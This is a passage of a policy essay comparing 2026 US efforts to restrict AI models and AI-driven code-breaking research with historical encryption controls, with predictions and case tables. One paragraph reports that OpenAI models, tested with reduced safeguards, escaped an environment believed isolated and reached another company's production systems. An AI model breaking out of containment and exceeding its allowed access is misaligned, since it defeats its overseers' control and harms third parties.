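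Encryption fits the model reasonably well, since the controls mostly delayed less careful users, including Americans. A restriction on American open-weight models would similarly do little against a state with its own models. It might do more against opportunists, but only if they could not switch to a foreign model. In July 2026 the British institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025 tests. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so an American restriction alone might gain only months.

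China could restrict its companies' future releases as well. If both governments did so, anyone else who wanted a comparable model would have to steal one or pay to train it. The encryption precedent offers little guidance on that situation, because anyone could copy a good cipher from a textbook for almost nothing. It offers even less on hosted models, which a government can have switched off without recalling any copies.

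### Five predictions

If AI follows the pattern of encryption, the following should happen. Each prediction comes with a result that would refute it.

1. Government review of papers before publication will work only in small areas, such as code-breaking. This is wrong if an agency reviews most of the papers at a large AI conference for two years without delaying them and keeps the authors' cooperation.

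2. If the United States restricts open weights and China does not, a foreign model as capable as the restricted ones will be available to download within a year. This is wrong if a year passes and independent tests find no such model.

3. A fixed legal limit on training computation will be out of date within five years. This is wrong if a government leaves one unchanged for that long and it still covers every model that official testers consider among the most dangerous.

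4. Controls that cost the leading American developers sales will loosen first for large commercial customers and last for individuals, while controls that those developers support will last longer. This is wrong if individuals get relief first, or if the government drops limits on open weights while the leading closed developers still want them.

5. Restrictions on capable models will delay small defenders, such as hospitals, more than they delay hostile states. This is wrong if most small defenders have working protection from a restricted model before those states obtain an equivalent. Checking it would require developers and security agencies to record when each group got access and when the defenders finished installing their protection, which Commey lists among the quantities that nobody has yet measured.

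## How AI developers have answered calls for restraint

Four cases since 2019 are an early test of these predictions. In the first, OpenAI decided on its own to hold back a model. The US government initiated the other three.

| Case | Who asked | Authority | Who complied | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Nobody outside OpenAI | None needed | OpenAI | Researchers who thought the company exaggerated the danger |
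| Rule on model weights, January 2025 | Commerce Department | Export law | Nobody had to before the rule ended | Mainly Nvidia and other technology companies |
| Order on two models, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Export law | Anthropic | EFF, and a customer that sued |
| Pause on code-breaking research, 2026 | The NSA, according to anonymous sources | Unclear | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the same sources | Independent experts and, privately, some researchers |

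### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, looking for signs of misuse between releases. OpenAI called the decision an experiment. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger, and others complained that they could not check its results without the model.

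Outsiders rebuilt the model before OpenAI released it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy in June and planned to publish it, but decided not to after talking to OpenAI staff and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version, which took about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had no power to stop Gokaslan and Cohen, just as the NSA had no power to stop John Gilmore from posting Merkle's paper.

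A substitute for GPT-2 appeared within six months, well within the year given in the prediction about open weights. That prediction concerns government limits, however, and today's leading models cost far more to copy. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Like the NSA's clean record of reviewing papers, this could mean that caution prevented harm or that there was little harm to prevent.

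### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the first US export controls on model weights. With some exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies, a developer would need a licence to send a model's weights abroad if:

1. the developer had not published the weights,
2. training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, and
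3. the model was more powerful than the best open-weight model.

The department exempted open weights of any size because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. A company would therefore need a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer, but could publish them without one. Inventors in the 1970s could similarly avoid patent secrecy orders by publishing first.

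The comparison with the best open-weight model would have freed closed models from control as open ones improved, so the drafters evidently expected the 10²⁶ limit to go out of date. How quickly that would have happened is unknown, because the department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

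The same rule capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could buy. The cap drew most of the opposition, including a public attack from Nvidia. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it to be stricter. Developers that sold access to hosted models would have lost little from a limit on exporting weights, whereas chip makers stood to lose a great deal from the cap. The outcome fits the explanation that lost sales ended the encryption controls, but it counts slightly against the prediction that a control will last longer if the leading developers support it.

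### The June 2026 order

The order of June 12, 2026 applied even to foreigners living in the United States, and it led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models for everyone. Anthropic had announced that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Woodward and Rogoyski write that this kind of ability reportedly prompted the order. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without notice and had no remedy under their contracts.

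The prediction about lost sales fits this case better. According to the title of a law firm's update that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the department authorised release to "specific trusted partners" that same month, and wider access to the more popular model returned on July 1. The control directly hurt a leading developer, and it was eased for ordinary customers after 19 days, while exporters of encryption software had waited most of a decade. Commercial pressure would explain the speed, though officials may simply have got the safeguards they wanted.

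The order cut off defenders too, and nobody has published evidence that it delayed a hostile state.

An export order could not cover everything that worried officials. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken out of a test that OpenAI believed was isolated, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators were focusing too much on the terms on which companies release models and too little on how companies run them. The NSA's request that autumn concerned what companies did with models they had not released.

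### The pause on code-breaking research

A large quantum computer could break much of the public-key cryptography now in use. Nobody has built one, but NIST has already published post-quantum standards that rely on different mathematics. Organisations were planning to replace their older cryptography over several years when AI systems began finding weaknesses in it.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies and the Trump administration had been in private talks since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and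 the administration asked the companies to pause.

Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies did so at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had complied. The evidence for the main claims varies considerably:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses and told the government | Both companies, on the record |
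| Both are withholding their methods | Both companies, on the record |
| Anthropic's research has been on hold since October | One anonymous source |
| Google's research came almost to a standstill in November | Anonymous sources |
| OpenAI had recently paused, as of November 30 | The Information, a news outlet |
| The NSA asked all three companies to pause | Anonymous sources |
| The NSA has sent the companies proposed rules | Anonymous sources |
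| The NSA is "not slowing down advances in technology" | The NSA, on the record |

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that "in recent months" they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies neither announced nor denied a pause, but said they would restrict access to the findings, tighten security around their most capable models and add safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. They also planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

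The NSA responded to the press reports on December 8, saying it was working with AI companies to protect them from foreign spies "actively targeting" their technology and staff, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The article did not quote the agency on whether it had asked for a pause in code-breaking research. A company could stop that work and still develop its models at full speed, so the NSA's denial and the anonymous accounts could both be true.

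### What the companies withheld

Anthropic had also published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum algorithms. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that this work describes theoretical weaknesses in two of those algorithms, but that the NSA has announced no plans to abandon the one it uses. The companies said the findings they withheld were unrelated to this work. The withheld findings concerned systems that people depend on now, whereas many organisations had yet to adopt the systems covered by Anthropic's published work.

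Neither the companies nor the government has said which algorithms the withheld findings affect, or how badly. CyberScoop reporter Derek Johnson described how people online speculated without these details, with some fearing that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Bitcoin lost more than 20 percent of its value. Some of this alarm is probably unavoidable, because naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look.

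The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so nobody outside can measure the interval between them. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, they reached the same result within months of each other, while researchers outside GCHQ took more than three years to match its version of RSA. A third developer might soon reach that result too.

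### The proposed rules

On December 6 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering restrictions that would go further than a temporary pause:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking.

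The first look resembles the 1981 review procedure, except that the earlier procedure let authors refuse. The first look would be a good test of the prediction that prepublication review works only in small areas such as this one. The pause fits the prediction so far, but two months of reported compliance is a much weaker test than several years of review would be.

Clearances would be a bigger change because they would determine who could do the research at all, while the old review system covered papers already written. Reuters noted that the government often requires clearances for private employees on sensitive government projects but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

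The limits on users could affect the most people. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) described the policy as a directive that would bar academics from using AI tools for encryption research without NSA approval. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding their own limits, but a model may not reliably distinguish an attacker from someone testing a hospital's software. Large companies can ask for an exemption or do their own research, while a small defender who depends on a commercial model has fewer options.

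The NSA's legal authority for any of this is unclear. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has usually handled controls on cryptography, as it did in the June order. The National Science Foundation questioned the NSA's claims to such authority in the 1970s, but none of the AI companies has publicly done so.

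### Arguments for and against the NSA's role

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government. In a podcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption a "special case". He said the government was right to decide how companies did such sensitive work and "who sees what when". His view is hard to reconcile with a statement OpenAI and Anthropic had issued the day before. In it, the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", which Johnson reads as an argument against restricting American research.

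Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for a long time, so his claim is too strong as a general rule, but it is more convincing here, where several well-funded companies are pursuing the same problems with similar tools. One of Reuters's sources said that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. A developer 90 days behind in general ability may not be studying cryptography at all, but if it is, an American company that stops its own cryptography research loses some of its lead.

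Soghoian also objects that the NSA both protects communications and spies on them. Wheatley quotes him as saying that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". An agency that sees every new weakness first can warn the public or use it to read other people's messages. The NSA did issue a public warning on December 2, sooner than even the companies expected by VandeHei's account, but outsiders cannot tell how much it left out. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, cites Dual EC, the suspect random-number method, as a reason to keep code-breaking research open. He also cites the flaw that Matt Blaze found in Clipper, which is less relevant because it let users escape government access and did not expose their messages.

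The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define secure encryption in 1982, opposed any slowing of the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepted that researchers should disclose dangerous results carefully, but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article in their joint statement and added that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", which was also the reason cryptographers gave in the 1970s for making designs public. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that leading companies and independent experts insisted that controls would harm national security.

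The effect of a pause depends on which cryptography a company would be testing. For the older algorithms, a pause gives people time to replace them before anyone finds a better attack. It also reduces the number of dangerous results that a spy could steal. For the new standards, a pause could do real damage, because organisations are about to rely on them for decades and need to know about any flaw before they switch. A rule against all AI code-breaking would stop this search for flaws in the new standards along with the riskier work on older algorithms.

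### Foreign researchers

American AI companies employ experts from many countries. Under a clearance rule, the companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for Americans. One of Reuters's sources said the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who would then lose permission to read it.

Export law had caused similar problems for professors with foreign students, but a professor could avoid them by publishing in an American journal first. A foreign employee without a clearance could not do the work at all. Some of these employees might continue it in another country, where the NSA would not see the results first.

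### From strong codes to ways of breaking them

In 2026 the NSA fears the spread of ways to break codes, which would let others read American messages, whereas in 1977 it mainly feared the spread of strong codes, which would stop it from reading foreign ones. It also worried about published code-breaking in the 1970s, but mostly because foreign governments might replace their weak ciphers in response. In December 2026 the NSA publicly urged the organisations that run US national security systems to replace their own ciphers faster.

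This change strengthens the case for secrecy, because a new attack endangers everyone who has not yet replaced the old cipher, while a new cipher protects the people who adopt it. The companies' decision to withhold their methods resembles Martin Hellman's view of how to handle a fast factoring method. The critics mostly object to restricting the research, not to withholding its most dangerous results.

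Replacing a cipher also does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. Castro notes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now. A delay in code-breaking would therefore protect old secrets even after everyone had changed systems, provided that adversaries were delayed too.

### Why companies complied

Some academics cooperated with the NSA by withholding papers or sending it their manuscripts. But Hellman, George Davida and others argued with the agency in public, while none of the three AI companies has openly refused to pause. Apart from Altman's remarks, the companies have not explained why, though their circumstances suggest several reasons.

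AI developers depend on the government far more than a tenured professor did. Anthropic had learned from the June order that it could lose two products almost overnight because of a decision by officials. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, a practice he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that expects officials to examine its next model has good reason to accept a request about one area of research. Xerox made a similar choice over Merkle's paper.

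They also had less to lose by complying. An academic cryptographer needed to publish to have a career, but AI companies earn most of their money in other ways. The companies that fought export controls in the 1990s were defending products they wanted to sell. If that explanation is right, the pause could long outlast the June order, and AI companies would object more to broad limits on paying customers than to a halt in their own code-breaking.

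The decision burdened researchers more than the people who made it. Reuters's sources said researchers were frustrated, but, like Merkle at Xerox, they may have no government order to challenge in court. A cryptographer at an AI company who wanted to continue would be arguing with the employer as well as the NSA, whereas Hellman had Stanford's support.

The NSA also had far fewer people to persuade in 2026. Joseph Meyer's letter had alarmed a whole field, but now officials could speak privately to three companies, and the matter stayed secret for months. A pause that covers all three keeps any of them from falling behind the other two. They could still fall behind Chinese developers, and if one of those developers published a serious attack first, the American companies would have much less reason to keep waiting.
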